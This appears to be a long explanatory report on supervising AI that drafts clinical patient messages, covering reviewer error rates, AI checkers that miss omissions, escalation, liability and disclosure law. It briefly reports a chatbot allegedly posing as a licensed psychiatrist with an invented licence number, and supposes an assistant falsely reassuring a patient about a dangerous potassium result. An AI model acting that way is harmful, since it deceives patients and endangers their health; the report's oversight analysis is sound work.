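A reviewer who sees the AI's draft first may accept its assessment uncritically. Amoei and colleagues therefore propose that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. For patient messages, the doctor could write one line, such as "mild anaemia, probably heavy periods, start iron, repeat in six weeks", and let the software turn it into a full reply. The doctor would then check whether the AI had followed her decision, which is much easier than checking whether the AI's decision was right. This takes longer than approving a finished draft, so a clinic might require it only for abnormal results and new symptoms.

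The same order doesn't work when the AI is supposed to give a second opinion, because an AI that has seen the clinician's answer is more likely to repeat it. In an analysis of 58 cases that Amoei and colleagues cite, the model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

Two checks also catch fewer errors if they tend to fail on the same patients. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example in which the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many, because both are more likely to err on difficult cases.

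The paper recommends that each hospital measure this overlap on its own cases before buying a system, and send disagreements between clinician and model to a second clinician. The principle is sound, but the measurement requires many cases. By the paper's calculation, even a clinician and model whose errors are unrelated would pass the proposed test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000, which is more cases than most clinics will ever review.

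A second AI can check the first one's drafts, but the checker that Chen and colleagues built missed many errors. They gave the checker up to five similar messages that Stanford clinicians had already answered. On 100 drafts that a physician also reviewed, it found 58% of the specific errors the physician identified, and 44% of the error labels it assigned matched the physician's. Without the earlier messages, it found only 29% of the errors. It was especially weak at detecting drafts that broke the clinic's own procedures, many of which were unwritten.

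AI checkers have particular trouble detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues removed, added or changed a fact in clinical notes, then had eight checker designs score each faulty note and its original. The checkers gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or changed, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50%. Asking the checkers whether anything was missing didn't work well with any wording the team tried.

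Checking worked better when the AI first listed every fact in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. The best version caught 36.9% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. On notes from commercial products, the same setting caught 85.1% but flagged 44.2% of the notes in which earlier checks had found no fault. The team, which runs a similar checker commercially, tested notes rather than patient messages. A clinic can still use the method to help its human reviewers. The software could list what the patient reported ("fever since Sunday", "takes methotrexate") beside each draft and mark which items the reply deals with.

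Reviewers have limited time, so they should focus on messages where errors are most likely or most harmful. If a clinic spreads review evenly across all messages, most of that time will go to routine refills. Amoei and colleagues suggest focusing on rare, unusual or urgent cases, and on drafts that change when the model runs again.

A clinic can also repeat the Biro experiment with its own doctors by adding a few faulty drafts to the review queue each week, blocking them from reaching patients, and counting how many the doctors catch. Doctors should know that the clinic does this, but not which drafts are faulty. The test estimates how often the clinic's doctors catch errors, and it keeps errors from becoming so rare that nobody looks for them.

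### What a clean record proves

After some months without an incident, managers will ask whether they still need all this review. A simple rule shows how much reassurance a clean record offers. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

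The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. In the Boston study, supervisors stopped none of 98 conversations for safety reasons. The 95% upper limit is 3 divided by 98, or about 3%, so the result is compatible with a system that needs stopping once in every 33 conversations.

| Cases without harm | Rate could still be as high as | Harms in the next 10,000 cases at that rate |
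|---|---|---|
| 98 | 3.1% | 306 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, and may be zero. The table shows only what the record can't rule out.

Even these limits are too optimistic if reviewers overlook harm. If they notice only one serious error in three, as the doctors in Biro's study roughly did, the limit triples, and 3,000 cases in which they found no serious error rule out only rates above 0.3%. The rule also assumes that future patients will resemble past ones and that the system stays the same. A clinic that tests its chatbot on young adults with colds learns little about how it handles older people with heart failure. When the vendor installs a new model, the clinic should restart its count of cases.

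### When the AI should hand over

Escalation needs a trigger, a named recipient, a time limit and a backup. Many clinics will think of the triggers and forget the rest. An alert sent to a shared inbox on a Friday evening may then go unread until Monday. The times below are a starting point for a clinic's doctors to adjust.

| Trigger | Example | Who receives it | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
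| Red flag | "My chest has been tight since lunch" | The duty nurse | 5 minutes | The duty doctor. The patient already has emergency instructions |
| Critical value | Potassium of 6.2 | The ordering clinician, or the on-call doctor out of hours | 10 minutes | A second doctor, and a message telling the patient to go to an emergency department |
| Distress | "I can't cope with this result" | A nurse, by phone | 15 minutes, or at once if the patient mentions self-harm | The duty doctor, and a crisis line number for the patient |
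| Request for a person | "Can I talk to someone?" | Reception or a nurse, depending on the question | 30 minutes in opening hours | A booked call at a stated time |
| Uncertainty | The patient's dose differs from the one on record | A nurse or pharmacist | Before the next dose is due | The out-of-hours service |
| Repeated misunderstanding | The patient asks the same question a second time in other words | A nurse | 30 minutes in opening hours | A booked call at a stated time |

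The clinic needs to define "uncertainty" in a way that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, because a language model can sound confident when it is wrong. The clinic can use visible signs, such as a missing fact that the answer depends on, a conflict between the patient's account and the record, or different answers when the software runs the same question twice.

Patients should not have to explain why they want to talk to a person. If the assistant asks why, or offers to help one more time, some will give up. The patients most likely to ask for a person may also be the ones the software serves worst, such as people who write in a second language.

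The patient must receive the emergency instructions before the handover begins, because the alert to staff can fail. The person taking over should then get the patient's own words, a phone number and everything the AI has told the patient. A nurse who doesn't know that the AI suggested rest can't correct that advice. Once the handover begins, the AI should stop advising and tell the patient who will call, by when, and what to do if the call doesn't come.

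### The price of false alarms

Suppose 10,000 conversations include 100 real emergencies. The system flags 95% of the emergencies (its sensitivity) and correctly does not flag 90% of the other conversations (its specificity). It therefore catches 95 emergencies, misses five, and raises 990 false alarms from the other 9,900 conversations. About one in 11 of the alerts a clinician opens will be a real emergency.

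Changing the system's threshold trades one kind of error for the other.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 98% | 85 | 15 | 198 | About 1 in 3 |
| 95% and 90% | 95 | 5 | 990 | About 1 in 11 |
| 99% and 80% | 99 | 1 | 1,980 | 1 in 21 |

If nurses spend five minutes on each alert, the middle setting takes about 90 hours of nursing time and the most sensitive one about 173. The most sensitive setting therefore takes roughly 20 extra hours for each additional emergency it finds. Many clinics would consider that worthwhile for heart attacks.

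The calculation assumes that the nurse takes every alert equally seriously, but she may not after ten false alarms in a row. If she wrongly dismisses one real alert in 20, the clinic will miss about five of the 95 emergencies that the software caught, as many as the software itself missed. The clinic should set the threshold by how many alerts its staff can answer properly. If that threshold misses too many emergencies, the clinic should hire more staff before raising the sensitivity.

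Clinics also need to check whether vendors' sensitivity figures hold for patients who play down their symptoms. They can do this with scripted conversations in which the patient mentions the dangerous symptom late, briefly or in slang.

### Confirming that somebody acted

The same discipline applies to test results, which clinics sometimes failed to pass on to patients long before AI. In *Frequency of Failure to Inform Patients of Clinically Significant Outpatient Test Results*, Casalino and colleagues (2009) examined the records of 5,434 patients at 23 American primary care practices. For 135 of 1,889 abnormal results (7.1%), the practices had either not told the patient or not recorded doing so. The rate at individual practices ranged from zero to 26%. Some of those patients may have heard by phone from a doctor who didn't write it down.

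Electronic alerts did not stop abnormal results from being missed. *Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results in an Electronic Medical Record* (Singh et al., 2010) tracked 1,163 alerts about abnormal laboratory results in the US Veterans Affairs health system. Clinicians never acknowledged 10.2% of the alerts, and 6.8% of the results had no timely follow-up. Even among the results that clinicians acknowledged, 6.4% had no timely follow-up. *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh et al., 2009), an earlier study in the same health system, found that imaging alerts sent to two clinicians had about twice the odds of going unacknowledged, perhaps because each clinician expected the other to respond. This is a good reason to name one recipient and bring in the backup only when the time limit passes.

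All three studies predate the immediate release of results, which lets more patients see an abnormal value for themselves but doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it.

AI can make this failure harder to see. If the record marks a result "patient notified" as soon as the assistant sends a message, the result disappears from the doctor's list although nobody may have read the message. A clinic should track four separate events:

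1. The message reached the patient's account or phone.
2. The patient opened it. This shows only that somebody with access did so.
3. The patient understood what to do. The assistant can ask, "What will you do next, and when?" and pass any wrong or missing answer to a nurse.
4. The action took place, so that the repeat test has a result or the patient attended the appointment.

Only the fourth event should close the task. If a patient whose creatinine has jumped replies "Thanks, will do" but never comes for the repeat test, the task should stay open and return to the ordering clinician on the day the test becomes overdue. Ordinary software can check for overdue tests every morning without a language model.

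Telling patients about every result, including normal ones, also helps catch missing results. If a clinic contacts only patients with abnormal results, a patient whose result has gone missing hears nothing and assumes it was normal. Automation makes it practical to give every patient a date by which they will hear and a number to call if they don't.

### Proposals for oversight

Several organisations have proposed ways to supervise clinical AI, though none has written detailed rules for patient messages. *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, published by the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine in July 2026, recommends that hospitals treat AI much as they treat a laboratory test. They would define what the system is for, test it on their own patients before use, monitor it continuously and name the people responsible for it. Oversight would be light for scheduling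 software and much heavier for software that influences diagnosis or triage.

ADLM's most useful idea for patient messages is external quality assessment, in which laboratories regularly analyse samples from an outside body that knows the right answers. A similar scheme could test each clinic's chatbot with the same scripted patients and publish how many emergencies it recognised, so buyers could compare products. ADLM has a stake in this argument because it wants laboratory professionals to have a central role in governing AI, but laboratories do have long experience in detecting when a previously reliable system has begun to drift.

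In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on using AI. Their recommendations for hospitals include setting up formal governance, monitoring the quality of AI tools after deployment and reporting AI safety incidents confidentially. Shared reporting would help with rare harms, because a failure that one clinic may see once in five years could appear in national reports every month.

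Utah has gone further and attached numbers to the loosening of review. In January 2026 the state made an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system decides on prescription renewals. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
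| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of outcomes |

By the 3 ÷ n rule, 250 renewals without harm would be compatible with a harm rate as high as 1.2%. At that rate, up to 12 of the next 1,000 patients, in the second phase, could receive a harmful renewal before a physician reviewed it. If neither phase produced any harm, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%. Suppose the system handles 10,000 renewals a month in the third phase and ten of them are dangerous. A random 5% review would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten.

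In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It objected that nobody had consulted it before the launch, and that overseeing refills is "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners". The state declined, pointing out that physicians were still checking every renewal in the first phase. It promised to consult the board about future health agreements. The state's reply doesn't address the board's objection to the later phases, when patients will receive some renewals that no physician has checked.

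Bills in Idaho and Iowa would license the software itself. Both follow a model from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, and would create a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice. Companies would need a licence specific to their system's clinical function and level of independence. They could start with a two-year provisional licence under state supervision, while the system had to meet safety benchmarks. Both legislatures have adjourned for the year, and Manatt Health doesn't expect either bill to advance in 2026.

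Licensing AI systems by their degree of autonomy is appealing because a system that repeats approved text needs less scrutiny than one that changes treatment. But medical licensing depends on doctors changing little from month to month, and a vendor can replace a model overnight. A useful licence would therefore have to cover a specific version and task, and significant updates would require new tests.

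Clinicians can also set limits on the system in advance. In June 2026 the company UpDoc announced that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared its AI product, which talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their medicine doses within limits that their clinician sets. This resembles the written protocols that nurses follow.

### Whether to loosen review over time

One argument for loosening review is that approving harmless messages takes up time doctors could spend on patients who need them, and makes patients wait longer for answers. Review may also give false reassurance. If doctors miss two thirds of errors, a clinic might protect patients better by having them review a tenth of the messages carefully than all of them in a hurry. And if evidence can never lead to looser rules, clinics have little reason to collect it.

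The argument against removing review is that confidence grows faster than the evidence. A few hundred cases with no harm found feel like a strong record, but they can't rule out a harm rate that would injure many people at a large health system. When reviewers miss errors, the record also looks better than it is, so the clinics with the weakest review may be the quickest to conclude that they no longer need it. Commercial pressure also favors removing review, which saves money immediately, over restoring it, which requires finding staff.

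Both arguments support loosening review for one type of message at a time, against a standard that the clinic sets before it sees the review results. For normal thyroid results in patients on an unchanged dose, for example, a clinic might require 3,000 consecutive messages without a serious error. Reviewing them at one minute each would take only 50 hours. If the planted errors show that reviewers catch two thirds of faults, finding no serious errors in those messages would put the upper limit on the serious error rate at about 0.15%. The clinic's doctors would have to decide whether that is low enough, and might well accept it for a thyroid test but not for a question about chest pain.

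After that, the clinic could move to audit, with a written rule for returning to full review. One serious error should restore full review until someone has found the cause. A new model or a new group of patients should also restore it. A named person must have the authority to switch the system off the same day, without asking the vendor or waiting for a committee.

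## Who is accountable, and what patients are told

A clinic that no longer reads every message accepts that some wrong ones will reach patients, and it should know beforehand who is accountable for them. Suppose that when the man's potassium came back at 6.2 on a Friday evening, his portal assistant told him the result was fine for someone on his tablets, instead of sending the emergency text. He goes to bed reassured. On Sunday his heart stops. An ambulance crew revives him, but he has lasting brain damage.

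His family could sue the clinician who ordered the test, the clinic, the laboratory and the company that developed the assistant. Much would depend on whether the assistant sent the message by itself or a clinician approved it first. No American appeals court appears to have decided who pays when a language model misreads a patient's test result, so lawyers would have to argue from rules written for people and for ordinary products.

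### Duties that come with any result

The American Medical Association (AMA) notes that the federal laboratory rules, known as CLIA, require a laboratory to release results to the clinician who ordered the test. The laboratory must also alert that clinician at once if a value suggests an immediate danger to life, and must issue a correction if it discovers an error in a reported value. The patient's regular doctor becomes responsible for following up on a test ordered by another clinician only by agreeing to do so in advance. The AMA suggests that a central team handle results that arrive after the ordering clinician has left. Under these rules, sending the patient a message doesn't replace having a clinician act on the result.

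Under Opinion 2.1.5 of the AMA's Code of Medical Ethics, doctors should make sure that patients know when and how they will get their results, and what to do if nothing arrives. If a third party gives the patient the result directly, the ordering doctor should know beforehand and be able to see what the patient will be told. Immediate release of results to patients has already made advance notice difficult. An AI assistant that interprets a result in a chat the doctor never sees fits the opinion even less well.

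In *Good medical practice*, Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) holds doctors personally accountable for their work and expects them to be able to justify their decisions, including those they make with the help of AI. When a doctor delegates to a colleague, the GMC holds the doctor accountable for choosing someone competent, and the colleague is accountable for what they then do. A chatbot has no professional registration that a regulator could take away, so if a doctor delegates to one, nobody takes on the colleague's share of the responsibility unless the hospital does.

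Ethics codes aren't statutes, but courts and licensing boards can use them as evidence of what a careful doctor would have done.

### What each party would face

| Party | Main question in a claim for damages | Who else could act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering clinician | Did she deal with the result as a careful clinician would? | The state medical board |
| Clinic or hospital | Did it choose, test and supervise the assistant with reasonable care? | The state health department, and in California the licensing boards that will enforce AB 1979 |
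| Laboratory | Was the value right, and did it raise the alarm? | The federal agency that enforces CLIA |
| Developer | Was the software defective, or sold without proper warnings? | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if the software is a medical device, and the state attorney general |

In a malpractice claim against the clinician, the family would have to show that her care fell below the professional standard and that this caused the injury. If she approved the draft, she would have little defence, because she could see the figure 6.2 and any doctor should know what it can mean. Blaming the software would hardly help, since the court would ask what a careful clinician would have done with the same draft.

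If the AI assistant sent the message without review, the clinician never saw it. She had still ordered the test, though, and the laboratory's call should have reached her or a colleague on duty. If somebody took that call and did nothing, the assistant's error doesn't excuse them. But if the clinic's software marked the result "patient notified" and removed it from her list, most of the fault would lie with the clinic.

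A clinic can be liable for its own negligence and for that of its employees. Software isn't an employee, but a clinic would struggle to deny responsibility for an assistant on its own portal. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for what its website chatbot had told a customer about fares. Under a California statute, AB 316, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Legislature's summary.

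Missouri hospitals have more room to argue that they aren't liable. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1598* reproduces the state's malpractice statute, under which a health care provider generally isn't liable for the acts of another entity that it doesn't employ. A hospital could say that the message was the vendor's act. The family would then try to prove that the hospital itself had been careless, for example by never testing the assistant on a high potassium result or by leaving nobody on call on Friday evenings.

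Documents from the vendor may help to prove this. From January 2027, California's SB 503 will require developers of clinical decision support to give customers a statement of intended uses and foreseeable risks, and information on performance and training data, according to Holland & Knight. If a vendor warned a hospital that its software handled potassium badly and the hospital used it anyway, a jury would probably hear about the warning. A disclaimer in the chat window ("AI can make mistakes") is unlikely to protect the hospital from liability. California's Supreme Court decided in *Tunkl v. Regents* in 1963 that a hospital can't make patients sign away the right to sue for negligence.

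The laboratory is unlikely to be blamed if it measured the potassium correctly and phoned the result through. If it didn't phone, it could share the blame, because a call might have brought the man in that night.

The family would also have to prove that his potassium was high. If the sample was damaged and his true level was 4.3, something else stopped his heart, and their claim over the message fails, even though the assistant was just as wrong to reassure him. A medical board, however, could discipline a doctor for approving the same message even if the patient came to no harm.

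Claims against the developer are the least settled. Under product liability law, a company can be liable for a defective product without proof that it was careless, but courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a Character.AI chatbot to go ahead, but that was an early ruling about a companion app and doesn't settle the question for medical software. A Louisiana bill would have treated chatbots as products and imposed strict liability on their providers, according to Manatt Health, but it did not pass. In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026.

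Makers of drugs and devices often defend themselves by saying that they warned the doctor, who was responsible for warning the patient. An AI developer could try this defence if a clinician approved the draft message. It works poorly for an assistant that talks to patients directly, because no doctor is there to pass on the warning.

Whatever a court decides, the contract between the clinic and the vendor may determine who ultimately pays. A small clinic should read the indemnity clauses, which set out who reimburses whom after a claim, before it looks at the product's features. It also needs the right to obtain the full chat log and a record of which model version wrote each message, because nobody can reconstruct what happened without them.

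### Whether the person who signs should take the blame

Hospitals generally hold that the clinician who signs is responsible. In its talking points against AB 2575, a California bill on AI in health care, the California Hospital Association writes that clinicians hold "full authority over care decisions and full accountability for treatment". This rule has advantages because the patient knows whom to ask, the clinician has a reason to read the draft, and medicine has long worked this way when a senior doctor signs a trainee's note.

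The objection is that the rule blames people for errors they could not realistically catch. In the planted-error study, at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each faulty draft. The hospital chooses the vendor and decides how many drafts a doctor reviews in an hour, so it has more influence over how many errors are missed than the doctor does. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this arrangement, in which a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

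Liz Ortega, a Democrat in the Assembly, introduced AB 2575 to write the objection into law, and the California Nurses Association co-sponsored it. National Nurses United's *A.B. 2575* (2026) lists the bill's aims as telling workers when AI is in use, protecting clinicians who override it, and ensuring that developers and deployers can be held responsible for harm.

Under the amended liability clause in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, a defendant could not argue that a health worker's failure to override the software was a superseding cause, which is a later event that relieves the first party of liability for an injury. The clause covered anyone who had "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" the system. News coverage tended to describe it as a rule for developers, as Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine* did, but "selected, or deployed" also covers hospitals.

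Suppose a doctor approves a draft that misses a blood clot, and a jury puts the patient's loss at $1 million and assigns 40% of the fault to the developer, 35% to the hospital and 25% to the doctor. If each pays its own share, the developer owes $400,000. If the court instead accepts that the doctor's failure to override the draft was a superseding cause, the developer owes nothing and the doctor may have to cover much more of the loss. This defence could also help the hospital, particularly in California, where most private hospitals can't employ doctors directly and so aren't automatically liable for the doctors' mistakes.

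AB 2575 would have removed only the all-or-nothing version of the argument. Defendants could still have disputed causation and foreseeability and presented evidence that others were partly at fault, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. In the example, the developer could still have argued to the jury that the doctor deserved 60% of the blame.

Developers may find the superseding-cause defence weak even without AB 2575. Courts usually accept it only when the later mistake was too unusual for the first party to have expected it. The planted-error study makes it hard for a developer to argue that missing an error is unusual. The clause would have spared patients from winning that argument in every case.

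A coalition of hospitals, doctors, health plans and life sciences companies opposed the bill. In a letter that the California Hospital Association published, the coalition warned of "significant liability and patient safety issues" and objected that a health worker could override the software "without review or supervision". This objection seems to conflict with the association's claim that clinicians already have full authority over care. The two positions are consistent only if the coalition is worried about workers who aren't licensed to make the decision, but the bill, as Capitol Weekly describes it, protected overrides within the worker's scope of practice.

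The bill came close to becoming law. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) shows that the Assembly passed it 48 to 15 in May. The Senate voted 18 to 10 in favour on August 28, but the bill failed because it needed 21 votes and 12 of the 40 senators didn't vote. Senators agreed the same day to reconsider it, and it then reached Governor Newsom, who vetoed it on September 30.

Holland & Knight report that he objected to the protection for workers punished "solely based on" an override, because he thought that standard impractical, and to having the labor commissioner, who lacks medical expertise, judge clinical standards. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, points out that his message doesn't discuss the liability clause. He praised the bill's goals and asked the legislature to try again, so the clause may well return.

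AB 1979 will require California clinics to preserve the clinician's independent judgement, but for now nothing in these bills protects a clinician who uses that judgement to reject drafts her employer wants sent quickly. Other employment laws may help her, but she would have to find one that covers her situation.

Rhode Island's 2026 law on AI in mental health care partly matches the objectors' position. Under the law, licensed professionals are not responsible for "vendor-controlled system designs, algorithms, or outputs", but are still expected to keep clinical judgement and oversight, according to Grady, LaMaster and Hopkins (2026), in *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare*. It is unclear whether a therapist who approves a bad output from a vendor's system is responsible for it.

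The AMA's policy on AI would place liability on whoever is in the best position to know the system's risks and prevent the harm. For AI-drafted replies, who that is depends on the error. A clinician who approves a draft that says "fine" beside a potassium of 6.2 should be held responsible, because the number was in front of her. If she is late in a long queue and approves a fluent reply that lacks a warning about a blood clot, her hospital should bear most of the loss, because it could have predicted that mistake. The developer should bear a share if the same omission recurs across many patients.

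A hospital that measures how often its reviewers miss errors takes on a legal risk. If the test showed that its doctors missed two thirds of planted errors and the hospital changed nothing, the record would be strong evidence against it. This risk is a poor reason not to run the test, but the hospital should ask its lawyers how to run it before starting, because many states keep some quality-improvement records out of court.

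### Missouri's bill on excessive reliance

Missouri's SB 1598, by contrast, would have made it easier to sue clinicians and hospitals. Under the bill, "unduly, detrimentally, or erroneously relying on artificial intelligence" in a patient's care would have counted as malpractice if it caused injury. Negligently choosing or installing an AI system would also have counted.

Manatt Health reads the bill as a rule that providers can't rely on AI output without appropriate judgement and oversight. That fairly describes "unduly", but "erroneously" could cover any reliance that turned out badly, even by a doctor who checked carefully and had good reason to trust the output. The bill had no matching penalty for ignoring a correct warning from the software, so a cautious doctor would have learned to use AI less, whether or not it helped patients.

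The bill's most practical provision concerned time limits. A Missouri patient normally has two years from the negligent act to sue. If the negligence was a failure to inform the patient of a test result, the two years start when the patient discovers the failure, or should have discovered it. This exception doesn't cover giving a patient an erroneous result. A message that reports the correct value but explains it wrongly doesn't clearly count as either a failure to inform or an erroneous result.

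The gap would affect patients who discover an injury years later, unlike the man with the high potassium, who was injured within days. For example, a clinic's AI assistant might tell a woman in 2026 that her rising creatinine is fine, and she might learn in 2029 that her kidneys are failing. If a court decided that she had received an erroneous result, her deadline to sue would have passed in 2028. SB 1598 would have given her until 2031, because it counted the time limit in AI cases from discovery, up to an outer limit of ten years.

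The bill did not pass. LegiPlex's *Missouri 2026 Regular Session All Bills* (2026) shows that it was introduced on January 28 and referred to committee on February 5. It lists no later action, and the session has since ended. MAOPS (2026), the state's association of osteopathic physicians, described the bill as a "conversation starter". The association worked with the same senator on a second bill, SB 1804, to stop AI from prescribing and dispensing medicines. Manatt Health counts about 20 bills nationwide this year on liability for AI tools and reported in the summer that none had passed.

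### When a chatbot is a medical device

The 21st Century Cures Act, which gave patients immediate access to their results, also removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. The definition now excludes administrative software. It also excludes software that stores or displays laboratory results, a professional's findings or general background about a test, unless its maker intends it to interpret or analyse the results. This distinction is close to the one between informational exchanges and clinical judgement.

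The Act also exempts software that supports a clinician's decisions, on four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information of the kind clinicians normally use.
3. It makes its recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can check the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

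In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption for clinicians' tools. For instance, the agency no longer plans to enforce device rules against software merely because it offers a single recommendation, when only one is clinically appropriate. The third condition comes from the statute, so the FDA can't waive it through guidance. Software that gives the same recommendation to a patient or carer is still not exempt.

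| What the software does with a potassium of 6.2 | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Shows the value and the doctor's comment | Not a device |
| Explains what a potassium test measures | Not a device |
| Drafts an explanation that a clinician checks against the record | Not a device, if it meets all four conditions |
| Tells the patient that the result is fine | Probably a device |
| Tells the patient to halve a dose | A device |

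According to Manatt Health, UpDoc's dose-adjusting product in June became the first with a patient-facing language model to receive FDA clearance. Hospitals were already using portal assistants by then, so the vendors of those assistants must be relying on one of the exemptions or on the FDA's practice of not enforcing device rules against low-risk software.

A product's regulatory status depends heavily on its intended use, which the FDA judges from the maker's claims and the product's design. A vendor can call its assistant educational even if it tells patients whether their results are worrying. Before buying, a clinic should ask which exemption the vendor relies on and get the answer in writing. A hospital that builds its own assistant should ask its lawyers which exemption it can rely on, because the hospital may be the manufacturer.

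FDA clearance doesn't normally stop an injured patient from suing. The Supreme Court has held that federal law blocks many claims over devices that went through the FDA's strictest approval process, but most software reaches the market through less strict processes, and patients can still bring those claims.

### Pennsylvania's claim of unlicensed practice

In early May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI. One of its chatbots allegedly presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invented Pennsylvania licence number. Manatt Health explains that the state is arguing under its Medical Practice Act that the company itself practised medicine without a licence, rather than alleging negligence or consumer deception. The state wants a court order requiring the company to stop.

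This theory appeals to regulators because they don't have to wait for an injury or prove what caused one. It would also avoid disputes over whether software is a product and whether a doctor's mistake broke the chain of causation. No court has yet ruled that Character Technologies violated the law.

The case is quite different from that of a hospital's portal assistant, which is normally identified as software and operates under licensed clinicians. But states often define medical practice by what a person does as well as what they claim to be. If the court accepts that a company can practise medicine through its chatbot, a prosecutor could make the same argument about a vendor whose assistant explains potassium results to patients. A clinic can at least avoid the simplest form of the complaint, that its assistant poses as a clinician, by not giving it a white coat or a name like "Nurse Emma".

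Manatt Health counts six state laws passed this year that prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health providers. Broader bills covering every licensed health profession had all failed or stalled by the summer.

### What patients must be told about AI

Patients need to know who or what wrote a message to judge it properly. California's AB 3030 requires a notice on AI-generated clinical messages that no provider has read, and Utah requires disclosure of AI use in high-risk interactions. Other places have different disclosure rules.

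| Rule | Starts | Who has the duty | Does it cover an AI-written message about a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | January 1, 2026 | The provider of care | Yes, through a disclosure when care first begins |
| Rhode Island, law on AI use by health care providers | June 22, 2026 | The provider or facility | No, only AI that documents visits |
| Rhode Island, law on AI companions | January 1, 2027 | Whoever operates the companion | Probably not |
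| European Union, AI Act, Article 50 | August 2, 2026 | The company that supplies the AI system | Yes in a chat, unless it is obvious that the patient is dealing with AI |

Texas has the broadest disclosure duty. AGG's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* says it covers virtually any AI system used in connection with health care. The provider must disclose its use of AI in plain language on the day it first treats the patient, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency, and can do so by linking to a web page. A provider that doesn't comply risks civil penalties and action against its licence. Unlike California's law, the Texas rule as AGG summarises it has no exception for messages a clinician has read.

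A patient who clicked past a link to a clinic's general AI notice in January is unlikely to remember it when a message about her kidneys arrives in October. From that notice she would learn only that the clinic uses AI somewhere, which she probably assumed already. From a notice on the message itself, she would learn that AI was used for that message.

A separate Texas law, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI in diagnosis if they stay within their licence and review every record that the AI creates. A Texas clinic needs both the disclosure and the review.

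Rhode Island requires providers to tell patients when an AI scribe is listening in the consulting room, the AI tool patients are most likely to notice. Providers must also check the finished note for accuracy. The law does not cover an AI system that writes to the patient the next day.

The state's law on AI companions requires them to remind users at the start and every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. It covers systems that simulate a continuing human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. A plain portal assistant does none of this, but a hospital should check the definition again if it gives its assistant a memory and has it ask each morning how a patient is coping with her diagnosis. Grady and colleagues put the penalty at up to $15,000 a day.

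The European rule requires the company that supplies an AI system to design it so that people who interact with it directly know, no later than their first use, that they are dealing with AI. A patient whose doctor edits and sends an AI draft is dealing with the doctor, so this rule doesn't require a notice.

In September 2026, California also passed AB 1609, a general law on customer service chatbots. Starting in January, it will require businesses with revenue above $500 million to make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of a request during business hours. Holland & Knight note that the law exempts hospital communications about providing, managing or paying for care, so it won't give this right to patients disputing a hospital bill.

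### How patients react

The evidence suggests that telling patients a clinic uses AI puts them off slightly, and that their objections depend a good deal on what the AI is doing.

For *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), Foresman, Biro and colleagues spent two hours with 17 patients and family members, who discussed five uses of AI in small groups and rated their comfort with each from 1 to 5.

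| What the AI does | Average comfort | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Writes notes during a visit (digital scribe) | 4.24 | 2 to 5 |
| Finds a slipped disc on a scan, which a radiologist then confirms | 4.00 | 2 to 5 |
| Prompts a doctor to offer an HIV test | 3.94 | 1 to 5 |
| Reviews the patient's records on the portal after laboratory work and offers opinions | 3.68 | 2 to 5 |
| Appears as a virtual human and tells the patient that she has diabetes | 1.68 | 1 to 4 |

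The paper concludes that comfort fell as human involvement decreased. Most of the drop is in the last row, where a virtual human replaced the doctor, looked like a person and delivered a new diagnosis. It's impossible to tell from the ratings which of these three differences people minded most.

The score of 3.68 is troubling because the portal scenario describes a chatbot giving its opinion on a patient's records after a blood test, when false reassurance is harmful. People were nearly as comfortable with this as with a tool that only prompts a doctor, so patients' comfort is a poor guide to safety. The group was also small and unusually well educated, with 11 of the 17 holding a master's degree or higher.

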